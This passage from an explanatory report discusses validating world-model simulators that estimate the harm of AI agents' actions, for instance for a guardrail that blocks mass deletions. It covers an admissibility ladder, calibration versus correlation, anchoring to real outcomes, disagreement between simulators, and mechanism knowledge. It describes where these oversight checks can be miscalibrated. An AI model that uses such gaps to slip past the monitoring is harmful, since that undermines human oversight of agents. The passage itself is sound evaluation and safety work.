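Some mismatches may be harmless, because the comparison penalises differences in detail even when both descriptions are reasonable. But in more open-ended situations, the language models made choices that would change a harm estimate. Claude Opus 5 included chance in 10 of its 11 valid models, while GPT-5.6 Sol included it in only 1 of its 11. Once the starting point and everyone's actions are fixed, a model without chance can give harm only a probability of 0% or 100%. Naming the country where a scenario took place also changed the structure of many models. Djaffal and colleagues haven't yet established whether those changes were justified, and they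 didn't measure the effect on later planning.

### Requiring evidence before using a simulator's verdict

People who want to use world models for testing have several replies to the circularity argument. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, accept the argument and propose that a world model must earn its role as a judge. Their "admissibility ladder" has five rungs:

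| Rung | What developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic and stable |
| L1 | The simulated world responds to actions, and different actions have different results |
| L2 | The model has declared limits on conditions and time span, and refuses cases outside them |
| L3 | People can detect failures beyond those limits and trace them to the simulator or to the system under test |
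| L4 | Within the limits, simulated results correlate with real ones |

A verdict counts as evidence of safety only at L4. To illustrate the lower levels, the team compared two driving models, Vista and Epona. Vista's videos were more realistic on the standard measure, but Vista was the worse test because it followed commands less closely. Its videos showed the commanded manoeuvre 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona. Its average path stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded one for 1.6 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for Epona.

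L4 avoids the circularity because it requires real outcomes, but a correlation with those outcomes isn't enough for calibration. If a simulator gives harm rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% for three kinds of action, and the real rates are 2%, 4% and 10%, the correlation is perfect but every simulated rate is 20 times too low. The simulator could be used to rank the three kinds of action, but its rates couldn't be used as harm probabilities. Developers would also have to compare the simulated rates with the real ones.

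The ladder gives no verdict on actions that were never taken. Oefinger and colleagues explain that a world model is reliable only for actions that the people or systems behind its training data actually took, which is the overlap condition again. Giving no verdict is better than returning an unsupported number, but it leaves the operator without a label. It also requires a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar cases, and the team says that no general method exists yet.

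### Real outcomes at selected points

An operator can also anchor a simulator by collecting real outcomes for a few actions, for instance through paired trials. These outcomes can quickly expose a large error. In the example where the predicted harm rate is 0.1% and the true rate is 2%, 150 executed actions would include at least two harms about 80% of the time. If the true rate were 0.1%, that would happen only 1% of the time.

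Measuring a smaller gap takes more data. With 1,000 independent real scores, an operator can estimate coverage at every threshold to within about 4.3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. This is precise enough to detect failures like those in the spacecraft studies, but far too imprecise for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 actions.

Anchors provide an independent check on the simulator, but only for the cases they cover. If developers adjust the simulator after every mismatch, the old anchors become part of its training data, as in the earth scientists' second round of tuning, and the next test needs new ones. For actions that the guardrail always blocks, the operator still has to assume that the gap between the simulator and reality is the same as at the anchors.

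### Simulators that disagree

Two simulators can give different predictions for an action that nobody has ever taken, so comparing them provides some information without any real outcome. If one gives a mass deletion a 0.1% chance of causing permanent loss and the other gives it 5%, the predictions are 4.9 percentage points apart, so at least one must be off by 2.45 points or more. The operator then knows that at least one simulator needs work, but not which.

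Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence, because two simulators, like two safety arguments, may share a weak point. The results above suggest that learned models often share one. Most of the video models in CaliBench sent too many balls to the middle of the peg board, so a majority vote among them would have confirmed the mistake. In Djaffal and colleagues' study, the choice of game affected the match with the reference more than the choice of language model did. An operator would therefore learn more by comparing a learned model with an engineered simulator than by adding another learned model. Even then, agreement about an action that wasn't taken can't set an upper limit on the error.

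### Knowledge of the mechanism

People sometimes know how an outcome arises before they see it. For example, a person can expect each face of a die to come up about a sixth of the time without rolling it, because the die is symmetrical and other dice have behaved that way. CaliBench relies on this kind of knowledge, since its reference probabilities didn't come from watching the scenes.

Sadeghi and colleagues used a simulation to establish the reference for a double pendulum. They solved the equations of motion from many slightly different starting positions and found that, over the length of the videos, the outer weight was on the left between 45% and 55% of the time. Physicists had tested the equations on other systems, and the video models had no part in the calculation, so this wasn't circular.

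The same reasoning can provide labels for blocked actions. An operator who reads the backup company's contract may find that the company closes accounts after 10,000 deletions in a day. With that rule added, the simulator can give a realistic harm estimate for mass deletions, even though the agent has never carried one out. Refusal and disagreement don't provide such an estimate, and the evidence for it comes from outside the guardrail's log.

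But the operator must also assume that the known mechanism is the only important one. The contract might omit an automatic fraud check that freezes accounts after 5,000 deletions. A simulator that follows the contract exactly would predict no loss from deleting 6,000 files, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.
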